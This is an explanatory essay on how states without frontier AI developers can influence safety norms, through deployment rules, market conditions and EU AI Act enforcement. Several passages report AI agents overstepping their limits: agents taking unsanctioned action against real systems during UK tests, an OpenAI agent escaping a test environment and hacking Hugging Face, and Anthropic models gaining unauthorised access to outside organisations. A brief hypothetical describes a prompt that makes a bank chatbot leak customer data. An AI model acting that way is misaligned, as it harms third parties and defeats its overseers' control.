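# Price-taker states in frontier AI: how countries without frontier developers can shape AI safety norms

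## Which countries buy frontier AI without building it

Frontier AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, meaning that each can do many different tasks and serve as the base of many products. A few companies train them, almost all in the United States and China. Everyone else pays for access or downloads the models those companies publish. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht counts 193 other countries with no frontier developer to tax and regulate. Their governments are still responsible for what the models do in local hospitals, schools and banks.

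### The price-taker analogy

In economics, a price-taker is a buyer or seller too small to move the market price. A village baker who buys two tonnes of flour a month at 500 euros a tonne is one example. If the baker stops buying, or buys twice as much, flour still costs 500 euros, because two tonnes is a tiny share of a market of hundreds of thousands. The baker therefore treats the price *p* as fixed and chooses the quantity *q* that maximizes the benefit of the flour minus *p* × *q*. The baker still decides what to bake with it, what to print on the label and when to throw out a bad sack.

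The government of a country without a frontier developer cannot refuse a licence for a training run in California, or order the developer to test a model before finishing it. It can put a sales tax on subscriptions, but it cannot tax most of the developer's profits. The developer decides what the model can do, what it refuses to do, what it costs and when to retire a version. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* describes the sellers as volatile young companies that still experiment with their prices and product ranges, and an ordinary customer takes their standard terms. The government does control who may use the model in its own territory, for what purposes and with which safeguards, and what happens to a firm that ignores the rules.

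"Price-taker state" is an analogy with no settled use in AI policy, where the usual term is "middle power". *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, applies that term to countries that cannot compete with the US and China in AI but still want to influence how others develop, deploy and govern it. Unlike "price-taker", which describes only a country's position in a market, this use of "middle power" partly describes ambition.

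The analogy with a baker buying flour is loose in places. The textbook flour market has many sellers, none of whom sets the price, but frontier AI has a few sellers who do. They can also treat customers differently by nationality, as the interruptions of foreign access to American models in 2026 showed. Governments, unlike bakers, can pass laws, which is why their influence is worth discussing.

### How few places build at the frontier

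Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, or "compute", so the location of AI chips is a fair first guide to which countries build such models. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States, about 10 percent in China (including the chips China makes itself), and some 18 percent in all other countries combined. Ownership is even more concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding 71 percent of the world total at the end of 2025. Much of this hardware is used for work other than training frontier models, such as serving cloud customers and running recommender systems. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at that date.

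Model counts show a similar pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. A model can qualify as notable through citations or historical importance without being at the frontier, so these counts probably overstate the smaller countries' role in frontier development. When models are weighted by the compute that went into them, the United States and China account for almost all of the total, according to a chart that Dror Poleg updated in August 2026.

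Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Most paying customers therefore buy on terms set by American companies. A country can be strong elsewhere in the supply chain and still depend on foreign developers for frontier models. Taiwan has no frontier developer, even though the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Chatham House sees no middle power that could feasibly match American and Chinese scale and spending.

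Instead of renting access to a model, a buyer can run one itself if it has enough hardware and the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Some developers do this. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far these open-weight models trail closed ones by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model reached each one's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

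Such figures depend on the day they are measured. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until somebody publishes a better open model. Averages are steadier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about three months in October 2025 and four months for early 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months using a different method, which compares the length of the tasks that open and closed models can finish. The gap is wider in hacking skills, which matter more for safety than a general score does. The British government's AI institute found four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and Epoch AI found six to seven in October 2026. All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models, which may be further ahead.

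A government willing to run an open-weight model that is some months old can avoid the developer's prices, but the developer's choices are harder to avoid. The leading open-weight models also come from China and the United States, and a ministry in Nairobi that downloads Kimi starts with the choices Moonshot made in training it.

### Where to draw the line

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the laws of "AI middle powers", which it defines as jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have some leverage over how firms deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. Because they host no developer, these jurisdictions cannot regulate models at the point of creation. Their leverage may come from their market, regional influence or rule-making. Nearly every country lacks a frontier developer,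 so leverage over deployment distinguishes Brazil or Japan from a state that developers could ignore. The definition deliberately leaves out wealth, because a list of rich economies would have missed Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties in the sample.

Schwab and colleagues define a frontier developer using the threshold in Senate Bill 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, which is 10²⁶ computing operations in training. A country hosts no frontier developer if, according to published outside estimates, no company headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model with at least that many operations by 30 July 2026. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the rate of Nvidia's H100, would need about 3,200 years to perform that many. A hundred thousand such chips at full speed would need a little under twelve days. Epoch AI estimates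 that the first model to reach this threshold was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

The compute threshold is only a rough proxy for "frontier". Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is below the threshold. Epoch marks that estimate as speculative, but OpenAI is clearly a frontier developer. The same data put Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10²⁵ and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 lower still. By those estimates, China would also count as a buyer, unless newer Chinese models have crossed the threshold. Schwab and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the US and China as the two builders.

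A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. Epoch AI projected around 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, so a company could pass that threshold and still be well behind the leaders, and its home country would have gained little. A more durable test is whether a government can regulate at the point where a developer determines a model's capabilities, which is what the threshold is meant to approximate.

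### France, Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada train and release general-purpose models, and Schwab and colleagues place both below the cut-off. Leicht calls such companies sub-frontier champions, which copy the leaders' most successful methods cheaply and a little later. The French government can regulate Mistral as it can any French company. But a duty on Mistral does not affect the American models that French firms also use, so France is still a price-taker towards OpenAI.

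The United Kingdom is harder to place. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to Alphabet, Google's American parent company. Judged by headquarters, the UK might count as a builder, but Schwab and colleagues include it among the middle powers. Data compilers tend to go by ownership. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as an American organisation, and Stanford HAI counts its research under Google. Ownership seems the better guide, since the parent company controls the budget and can move the work. Still, the laboratory's headquarters is subject to British law, whereas neither Canada nor Kenya hosts the headquarters of a frontier laboratory. Parliament has made little use of this power so far. Schwab and colleagues found twelve binding provisions on general-purpose AI in British law, but none puts a duty on model providers.

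The European Union meets the definition of a price-taker state, but the analogy fits it poorly. No company in the bloc has trained a model above the cut-off, so Schwab and colleagues count the EU itself as their twentieth jurisdiction. But few developers would lightly give up its market of some 450 million people, which gives it market power in the economic sense. The European AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models, can also demand information from a developer, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it from the European market. In France and Germany, all binding AI rules that impose duties on general-purpose models come from the EU. Each country would be a price-taker alone, but has market power when it acts together with the other 26 member states.

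### Norms, standards and two kinds of law

A norm is a shared expectation about how developers, users or states should behave, whether or not a law enforces it. One example is the expectation that chatbots tell people they are talking to a machine. A technical standard makes this expectation precise enough to check, for instance by specifying the notice and how to test that it appears. Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization publish standards, which firms follow voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them to. Soft law is official text that is not itself binding, such as guidance, codes of practice and national strategies. Hard law creates a legal duty, usually backed by a penalty.

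Whether a rule is legally binding is a poor guide to its effect. An expert on Chilean regulation told Schwab and colleagues that Chile's national consumer agency had recommended transparency about AI, that industry had resisted at first, and that chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI. This is one interviewee's account, but it describes a non-binding recommendation producing a norm without legislation.

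Any of these kinds of rule can apply at either of two layers. The model layer is the trained model, and the application layer is the products and uses that firms build on it. The provider is the company that develops and supplies a model or system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work. The layers matter because the developer's training choices affect every product built on the model. In an example from Schwab and colleagues, whether a model can generate sexual imagery of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, but the material may appear wherever people can use the model.

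### Who can change what in a bank's chatbot

Suppose a bank in Abu Dhabi offers its customers a chatbot that runs on a closed American model. Each customer's question goes, along with the bank's instructions, to the developer's servers, which return an answer. The developer is the provider of the model and the bank is the deployer.

| Feature of the chatbot | Who can change it | What the home state can do |
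|---|---|---|
| What the model knows, and which requests it refuses by default | The developer | Ask, or make the bank choose another model |
| Price, terms of service, retirement of old versions | The developer | Very little alone |
| The bank's instructions, the documents the chatbot may search, the filters on its answers | The bank | Set requirements for the bank |
| Whether an employee checks an answer before the bank acts on it | The bank | Require the check |
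| Notices to customers, records of conversations, handling of complaints | The bank | Require them and inspect them |

The state has power over banks even where no statute mentions AI. In 2026 the Central Bank of the UAE issued a guidance note on AI and consumer protection. The note is formally soft law, but an expert reviewer told Schwab and colleagues that a bank that ignores it risks its licence. The central bank already inspects the banks it licenses and talks to them routinely, so it could act without a new law.

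Suppose a cleverly worded message can make the model disclose another customer's details. The bank can cut the chatbot off from customer records, filter its answers or switch it off, and the central bank can require it to do so. But neither can retrain a closed model, so the repair has to come from the developer. Until the developer provides one, every other bank in the country that uses the same model has to work around the same flaw. If the bank had chosen an open-weight model, its engineers could train it further themselves and keep a version they trusted for as long as they liked. That training could also damage the developer's safeguards, and the bank would have to test for that.

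## The argument for influence and the case against it

A central bank in Abu Dhabi can make a bank check its chatbot's answers, but it cannot change the American model behind the chatbot. Authors disagree about whether this kind of local control can add up to influence over developers and other governments. The case that it can has four premises:

1. Harm occurs where people use models, and people use them nearly everywhere.
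2. A state controls what firms and public bodies do on its own territory, including what they do with foreign models.
3. By writing rules, running tests and handling complaints, a state learns things that developers and other governments do not know.
4. Norms form when many actors repeat a practice and write it into texts that others copy.

If all four are true, a price-taker state can help to form norms that developers end up following, without ever regulating a developer.

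Each premise needs qualification. Harm can occur before a model goes on sale. In the summer of 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. Harm also crosses borders. A fraudster can run a model in one country to rob a pensioner in another, and the pensioner's government has no control over that use.

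A price-taker state learns mostly about ordinary use of AI. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that most decision-makers, apart from the few with access to the most powerful models, lack the data, tools or networks to prepare for the next crisis. A regulator in Nairobi may well learn how a chatbot misreads loan applications in Swahili, but is much less likely to learn what an unreleased model could do to a power grid. Governments also fail to collect much of the knowledge available to them. Fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions that Schwab and colleagues found require anyone to share the result with a named authority.

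As for norms, Schwab and colleagues cite the practitioner Hodes, who expects "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments gradually become shared assessments, similar standards and market expectations that work much like regulation. This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The Chilean shopping chatbots that now identify themselves as AI are a domestic example, and nobody has traced the practice from Chile to a developer or another government.

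### An air hub that builds no aircraft

At a summit in India on 20 February 2026, Singapore's digital minister explained why a small state should care about the safety of technology it does not make (Teo 2026, *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*). Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus, she said, but it has to care how safely those companies build aircraft, who maintains and repairs them, and how controllers manage air traffic. Otherwise it could not run a thriving air hub or take responsibility for the millions of people who pass through the airport.

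The comparison with aviation works well for maintenance and traffic control. A bank that checks its chatbot's filters every month is doing something like maintenance, and a rule about which decisions the chatbot may make alone is a little like air traffic control. Manufacture is the difficult part. Teo gives a good reason for Singapore to care about it, but caring about how Boeing builds aircraft does not by itself give Singapore any power over Boeing.

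In aviation, that power comes from law. Nearly every country belongs to the Chicago Convention of 1944, under which the International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for airworthiness, crew licences and accident investigation. American and European authorities certify Boeing and Airbus designs before airlines may fly them, and other countries can rely on those certificates or refuse to. Singapore and Ethiopia don't build airliners, but both acted after the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2019. Singapore suspended all flights of that model into and out of the country a day before the American regulator grounded it, and Ethiopia, where the aircraft had crashed, led the investigation.

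A government would have far fewer means of blocking an AI model than of grounding an aircraft. Schwab and colleagues note that the only binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024, covers AI systems in general and creates no duties specific to general-purpose models. Of the twenty jurisdictions they cover, only the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. A model also doesn't have to be hosted in a country to be used there, since a server in Oregon can answer a question from Singapore. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) complained that people who borrow institutional models from other fields for AI had seldom examined in detail whether they fit. The aviation comparison is most useful for identifying what AI governance still lacks.

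Teo was cautious about regulation herself. She said badly targeted requirements could give citizens a "false promise" of protection. Her example of a well-targeted one was a Singaporean law passed in 2025 in response to AI-generated images that often target women and children. Online services had argued that they were not responsible for generating such material. Under the law they are not, but they have to remove a harmful image once somebody notifies them that they are carrying it. Singapore can enforce that without help from the developer whose model produced the image.

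In another session that day, Minister Josephine Teo described Singapore as a "trusted node" (Teo, 2026, *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the Fireside Chat on AI*). Other countries let its companies and people use their most sophisticated technology because they expect Singapore to keep the risk of misuse low. She said Singapore keeps that trust by acting consistently and on principle. If this works, good conduct gives Singapore access to the technology and some of the knowledge that shut-out governments lack. But the supplier decides who counts as trusted. A government that depends on that judgement has a reason to avoid rules the supplier dislikes, so the strategy may do more to protect Singapore's access than to spread its norms.

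### Why local firms are easier to regulate

The legal case for influence comes from a December 2024 post on the University of Oxford's law blog. In *Global AI Governance*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer distinguish developer states, where companies build foundation models, from deployer states, whose businesses adapt those models for particular uses. They argue that deployer states may succeed where data protection authorities have struggled.

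Data protection authorities had to take on a few very large foreign companies that knew more than they did and could hire away their staff. Adapting a model for a dental practice or an insurer is closer to ordinary software development, so Hacker and colleagues expect many firms to do it, including small ones. A government can punish a local firm without asking another country for help. Firms that obey the rules will want the government to catch competitors that do not, and some will sue those competitors. Deployers may also support rules on the developers whose models they use, because they want safer models and someone to share the liability with.

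Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that the argument depends on a competitive market of local deployers, and they advise governments to prevent concentration first. But a student in Lagos who subscribes to ChatGPT buys it directly from OpenAI, with no local deployer involved. As developers sell more finished products and agents directly, a government can reach fewer local firms, and its position becomes more like that of the data protection authorities. The blog post is also a prediction, with no record of enforcement to support it.

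Hacker and colleagues are much less confident that countries without frontier developers can influence those developers. Only a handful of states, which they call "regulatory oligarchs", can enforce their rules abroad. They think the others should form coalitions in the organizations that write technical standards, where each national body usually has one vote. Even there, they expect a hierarchy among countries to persist.

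### Leicht's case against trying to reach developers

The fullest case against influence is Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, published in January 2026. It addresses AI safety advocates, meaning the funders, researchers and policy organisations that worry mainly about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Leicht argues that they have treated middle powers as a way to change what American and Chinese developers build, and that they should stop.

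His first reason is that foreign rules on developers will not survive American opposition. If a rule starts to cost a developer real money, the developer complains to the US administration and adds its own economic pressure, and the foreign government gives way because it fears retaliation. On this account, only rules that cost developers little will last. Leicht applies this argument to the EU AI Act, although he calls the safety chapter of its code of practice "a very effective implementation tool". He says its main achievement may be transparency, and he doubts that it adds enough to what California's SB 53 already requires to justify the effort. He is harsher about the call for AI "red lines" at the United Nations, because he sees no way that the US government would let another country dictate its AI policy.

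Leicht also explains why such rules once worked. With the GDPR, the EU's data protection law and perhaps the main success, officials could settle technical provisions while few politicians were watching. By the time opposition grew, companies had built their compliance systems around the law. Leicht argues that each new attempt meets opposition sooner. Governments now treat AI as a major economic and strategic issue, and the US government closely watches who regulates US technology companies. He does not expect a Democratic administration to welcome European rules either.

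Negotiations have a timing problem too. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht argued in March 2025 that governments will change their minds about AI several times in the years it takes to agree a treaty. Talks that begin with deepfakes and copyright may end with misuse and military advantage, and by then ministers will have little use for compromises their officials made under different priorities. He therefore expects narrow agreements made after crises, like the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. A Chatham House paper on AI cooperation also concluded that durable governance may emerge only in response to a crisis.

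Leicht also claims that the attempt does damage. In the United States, safety advocates have to defend themselves against the charge that they want to import European governance. In middle powers, safety advocates ask a government to spend its scarce leverage over Washington on a benefit to the whole world, which makes them easy to ignore when politicians are thinking about the national interest. He cites these advocates' reluctance to support new European computing capacity for fear of adding another competitor to the AI race. These are an insider's political judgements and may be right, but he does not identify an American bill that failed because of a European one.

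Leicht would move the people and money to making deployment go well. He argues that criminals may target rich middle powers early because their governments have paid less attention to AI and may be slow to build defences. If AI moves income from local workers to American companies, a middle power will also have less to tax and redistribute than the United States. And if one side of a dormant conflict gains useful AI before the other, either might decide to attack while it has the chance. He thinks helping governments prepare for these problems would serve both safety and national interest, even if it made them less interested in regulating frontier models.

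### What Leicht accepts

This argument leaves room for a price-taker state to govern how AI is used. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) say that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Leicht agrees that much of the harm will fall in these countries and that their governments can do something about it. But he does not accept that good local practice will change how OpenAI or Moonshot develops its models.

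Even there, his January essay mentions a "door back" to influence over development for middle powers that first become strong. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he said that involving more countries in decisions about powerful AI would make very bad decisions less likely. Some of them could threaten to withdraw computing power or parts of the supply chain. He admitted that he could not explain step by step how this would make AI safer. The power he has in mind comes mainly from things developers need, such as data centres, rather than from the example set by a well-written law.

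### Replies to the critique

Schwab and colleagues answer that most of these governments have "already made the pivot that Leicht recommends". Their legislation mostly concerns procurement, public administration, online platforms and financial institutions. Of the 127 prohibitions in the sample, 90 address a use of AI, 24 address a capability and 13 address a harmful outcome. The critique therefore fits the EU, and to some extent South Korea, much better than the other jurisdictions.

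This is a good reply on behalf of governments, but Leicht was mostly criticising advocates, who may still be lobbying for rules on developers while legislatures do something else. It is also weak evidence about results, because Schwab and colleagues coded what the texts require and did not observe whether anyone complies, and only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria are exceptions to the pivot. They would place binding duties on providers, which is the approach Leicht expects to fail. All four were still before legislatures at the end of July 2026.

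A more awkward problem for Leicht is that his distinction between regulating development and regulating deployment depends on a rule's effects. He says that a condition for entering a market is a rule on development if a developer has to change how it builds models to meet it. If ten governments refused to buy any chatbot whose model failed a test for leaking customers' details, they would formally be regulating only their own purchases, but a developer that retrained its model to pass would have changed its development. Leicht could answer that ten modest customers are not worth a retraining run, or that Washington would object. The first answer seems strong unless some of the buyers are large. The second is weaker, because few politicians read the annexes to purchasing contracts, and he argues that technical rules do best when politicians are not watching.

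Chatham House is more hopeful than Leicht. Its paper on how middle powers can weather American and Chinese dominance says they can secure "durable influence" over AI's course if they choose deliberately where to specialise, where to depend on others and when to cooperate. But the think tank also expects the superpowers' lead to limit what middle powers can do. Leicht and Chatham House disagree partly about how much influence is worth having.

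### Countries that the debate leaves out

Both sides tend to picture a country with competent regulators and a seat at international meetings. Anthonio Oladimeji, who works on AI policy in Nigeria, objected to this in an online forum reply. He thought Leicht's essay was largely correct but written for places like Canada, the EU and the UK, whose interests American decision-makers already notice. He wrote that Nigeria has almost no representation in decisions about AI governance, so its problem is how to take part before others have set the rules.

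Treaty-making gives some support to this. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI convention. Schwab and colleagues report that five were Latin American and the rest were high-income OECD members, so none was African. Cameroon and Ghana joined the committee responsible for the convention as observers only in 2025, after the negotiators had finished the text. Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, document how international AI governance neglects the priorities of the "Global Majority", roughly the countries outside the rich West. They see national and regional strategies as the most practical way to correct this.

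Overseeing AI also takes money. When Hacker and colleagues wrote, the EU had set aside 46.5 million euros for its AI Office and the UK about 116 million for its safety institute. A country that cannot spend a tenth as much may have full legal control over AI use on its territory and still learn very little about it. The premises about control and knowledge are therefore weakest for the states that most depend on them.

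Oladimeji also rejects the choice between national interest and global safety. He says Nigerian officials respond poorly to talk of existential risk but at once to the fear that AI will displace workers and send the profits to San Francisco. An official who learns about misuse and failures of oversight because of that fear can protect Nigerians and contribute more at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency. Teo made a similar point about Southeast Asia, where she would begin with offensive AI-generated images and cyberattacks because ministers already care about them. If she and Oladimeji are right, the national agenda Leicht recommends could also give some countries influence over international norms.

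### What evidence would count

The clearest evidence of influence would be a developer changing a model or safety practice in every market because of a price-taker state's rule or test. The change would have to go beyond what California or Washington already required, and it would be stronger evidence if it survived American pressure. A smaller success would be for a regulator to find a fault in a foreign model, tell its counterparts abroad, and see them adopt the same test or clause.

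Leicht's view would gain support if developers repeatedly won exemptions from costly foreign rules after the US government stepped in, or if they met each country's demands with extra paperwork and sold an unchanged model everywhere. His claim about political damage would gain support if American legislators were ready to pass a safety measure but dropped it because opponents had tied it to Europe.

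Much of the evidence will fit both accounts. A developer that follows a foreign rule may have planned to do the same anyway, and an unenforced law has not yet provoked a fight. The bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria could provide a stronger test. If one of them passes and a regulator uses it against an American developer, the developer will have to comply, leave the market or ask the US government to intervene.

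## Market rules that reach the developer

A developer that dislikes a foreign rule can comply, leave the market, build a separate version of its model for that country, or keep the model as it is and write whatever documents the regulator wants. The choice depends mostly on cost, and it determines whether the country's conditions of sale affect anyone elsewhere.

Regulators in a large market hope that companies will adopt its rules worldwide because one version of a product is cheaper than several. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford named this outcome the "Brussels effect". She has since documented it in competition policy, environmental standards and data protection, among other fields, according to *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, a paper on the EU's AI Act. Under her theory, the effect depends on five conditions. Companies must want to be in the market badly enough to accept its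 rules, and the government must have the expertise and staff to enforce them. The rules must be strict enough that a product that meets them will pass almost anywhere else. Customers must keep buying when the rules tighten. The company must also find it impractical or too expensive to make a separate version for that market.

In *How EU regulation will impact the global AI market*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) distinguished this worldwide change in products from other legislatures copying the law. They tentatively expected the AI Act, then still a draft, to cause both.

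### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a country's market earns a developer 100 a year, and its government introduces a new safety rule. Writing documents costs the developer 2. Changing the model for the whole world costs 30. A separate version for this market costs 60, because the developer has to train, test and maintain a second model. The table shows what the developer has left after each choice, for this market and for two other cases. The "documents only" column applies only if the regulator accepts documents.

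| Market | Documents only | Change the model worldwide | Separate version | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One market worth 100 | 98 | 70 | 40 | 0 |
| One market worth 5 | 3 | −25 | −55 | 0 |
| Seven markets worth 5 each, with one identical rule | 33 | 5 | −25 | 0 |

A developer that can satisfy a country's market rule with documents alone will write them and leave the model unchanged. If the rule requires a change to the model, the developer does best to make that change everywhere, so customers in countries with no such rule get it too.

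If the government of a single market worth 5 to the developer insists on a changed model, the developer leaves. But if seven such markets adopt an identical rule, they are worth 35 together, and one change costing 30 satisfies all of them, so the developer stays and changes the model.

The seven governments have little room for disagreement. If two of them drop the rule, the other five are worth only 25 to the developer, and it leaves them. If all seven keep the rule but each adds its own requirement that costs 1 to meet, the total cost rises to 37 and the developer leaves all seven.

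The cost of a worldwide change also includes whatever the developer loses elsewhere. If the change makes the model refuse requests that customers in other countries like to make, the cost might rise from 30 to 70. A separate version at 60 is then the better choice for the market worth 100, and the rule has no effect abroad. Separate versions can also be much cheaper than 60. Training a second model is expensive, but filtering the answers sent to users in one country costs very little. A developer can therefore confine a rule about answers to one market more easily than a rule about what the model has learned.

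### Documents or a different model

Joel Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, argued in April 2026 that companies can vary AI compliance by market in a way they could not with data protection. Schwab and colleagues summarise his reasoning. To satisfy the GDPR, firms rebuilt their systems for collecting and storing personal data, and after that they had no economic reason to run a weaker system elsewhere. An AI developer can use the same trained model everywhere and change only the risk assessments and disclosures around it. Building the model is the expensive part, so the developer can cheaply give Europeans full documentation and everybody else the minimum. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where a duty to reduce risk may eventually require changes to the model itself. Even there, he thinks the EU can shape practice only if it specifies its requirements early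 enough.

Iradukunda had reached a different view in October 2025, in an essay about the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models on the blog of the ILINA Program, an AI safety research programme in Nairobi. The Code's safety measures all apply to the model rather than to the products built on it. Iradukunda argues that customising a model for each market would cost too much, so the Code becomes the worldwide baseline for every company that signs it.

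Iradukunda and Christoph disagree less than they seem to, because Iradukunda is writing about the models for which Christoph makes an exception. But a measure can apply to a model without changing it. If a developer tests whether a model helps people make biological weapons and judges the risk acceptable, it releases the same model with more documentation. The Code leaves much of that judgement to developers, who define their own levels of acceptable risk and promise not to proceed when a model exceeds them. Iradukunda therefore seems right about where the measures apply, but Christoph is probably right that most of them will have little effect, at least until a regulator rejects a developer's judgement.

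Safety documents written for one regulator can be useful to others. In *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (2026), Christoph imagines a developer's compliance team deciding whether to write its safety report for Europe alone or in a form that other regulators could use. He wants the EU to require a standard summary of each evaluation, stating which version of the model the evaluators tested, what access they had, how they tried to draw out dangerous behaviour and which hazards they covered. An Australian regulator could then decide whether the test met its own needs without repeating it. This would help a price-taker state with few testers, provided its regulator is allowed to see the summary.

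### The European Union's rules for models

The AI Act applies to any company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The first of its two tiers of duties requires every provider to document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The think tank interface notes that free and open-source models are exempt from the transparency requirements unless they pose a "systemic risk". The second tier covers models that pose a systemic risk. The Act presumes this of any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, but a provider can contest the presumption. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate smaller models.

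That threshold is a tenth of California's, and the difference matters. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-5 falls between the two.

Article 55 gives providers of systemic-risk models four further duties. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and cyberattack. Schwab and colleagues point out that even these rules do not require developers to use outside testers.

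The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were not on the list. The Act still applies to companies that don't sign, as Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains, and the Commission promises signatories less administrative work, so a signature is weak evidence that a company has changed its plans.

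The duties on model providers began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect on 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, left the start of enforcement for models unchanged. Gao (高, 2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the amendment postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse, and gave the AI Office, with some exceptions, supervision over products that a developer builds on its own model. The long postponements, which critics often cite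 as a sign that the Act is failing, affect applications, while the rules that reach foreign developers came into force on time.

### What the EU has enforced since August 2026

The Commission can use the AI Office's powers to question developers, test models and restrict their sale. It can now also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

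In the invented example, suppose the developer's worldwide turnover is 400. The largest fine would be 12, well below the 30 that a worldwide change costs, so a developer that expected only one fine would pay it. The threat of having the model withdrawn from the market is much stronger, as long as the developer believes it, because it puts the whole 100 at risk.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than thirty companies and also covered copyright, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web.

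The office had recent incidents to ask about. In July an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over particular incidents.

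By October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about those incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November the Commission sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission has not published the answers, but those about safety practices would be the best evidence yet of whether the EU's rules change what developers do.

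Up to late November, the only enforcement on record was requests for information. Three civil society groups were then still urging EU leaders to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. In their open letter, which Uuk also summarises, the groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check. The AI Office has few people for this, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

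Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported in September that legal experts were questioning how far the EU's powers extend. One likely difficulty is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents were taking part in the developers' own tests. If the exemption applies, the EU has much less power over an unreleased model that attacks a company in Paris than over one that OpenAI sells there.

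OpenAI and Anthropic had also published accounts of the incidents on 21 and 30 July, before the AI Office could enforce anything. They already had a legal duty to report serious incidents, so the Act may have encouraged them to publish. But public embarrassment and the risk of lawsuits also gave them good reasons to do so.

### South Korea's framework act

South Korea's Framework Act on artificial intelligence took effect on 22 January 2026. Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but in their section on evaluation they count Article 30 of the Korean act as such a duty.

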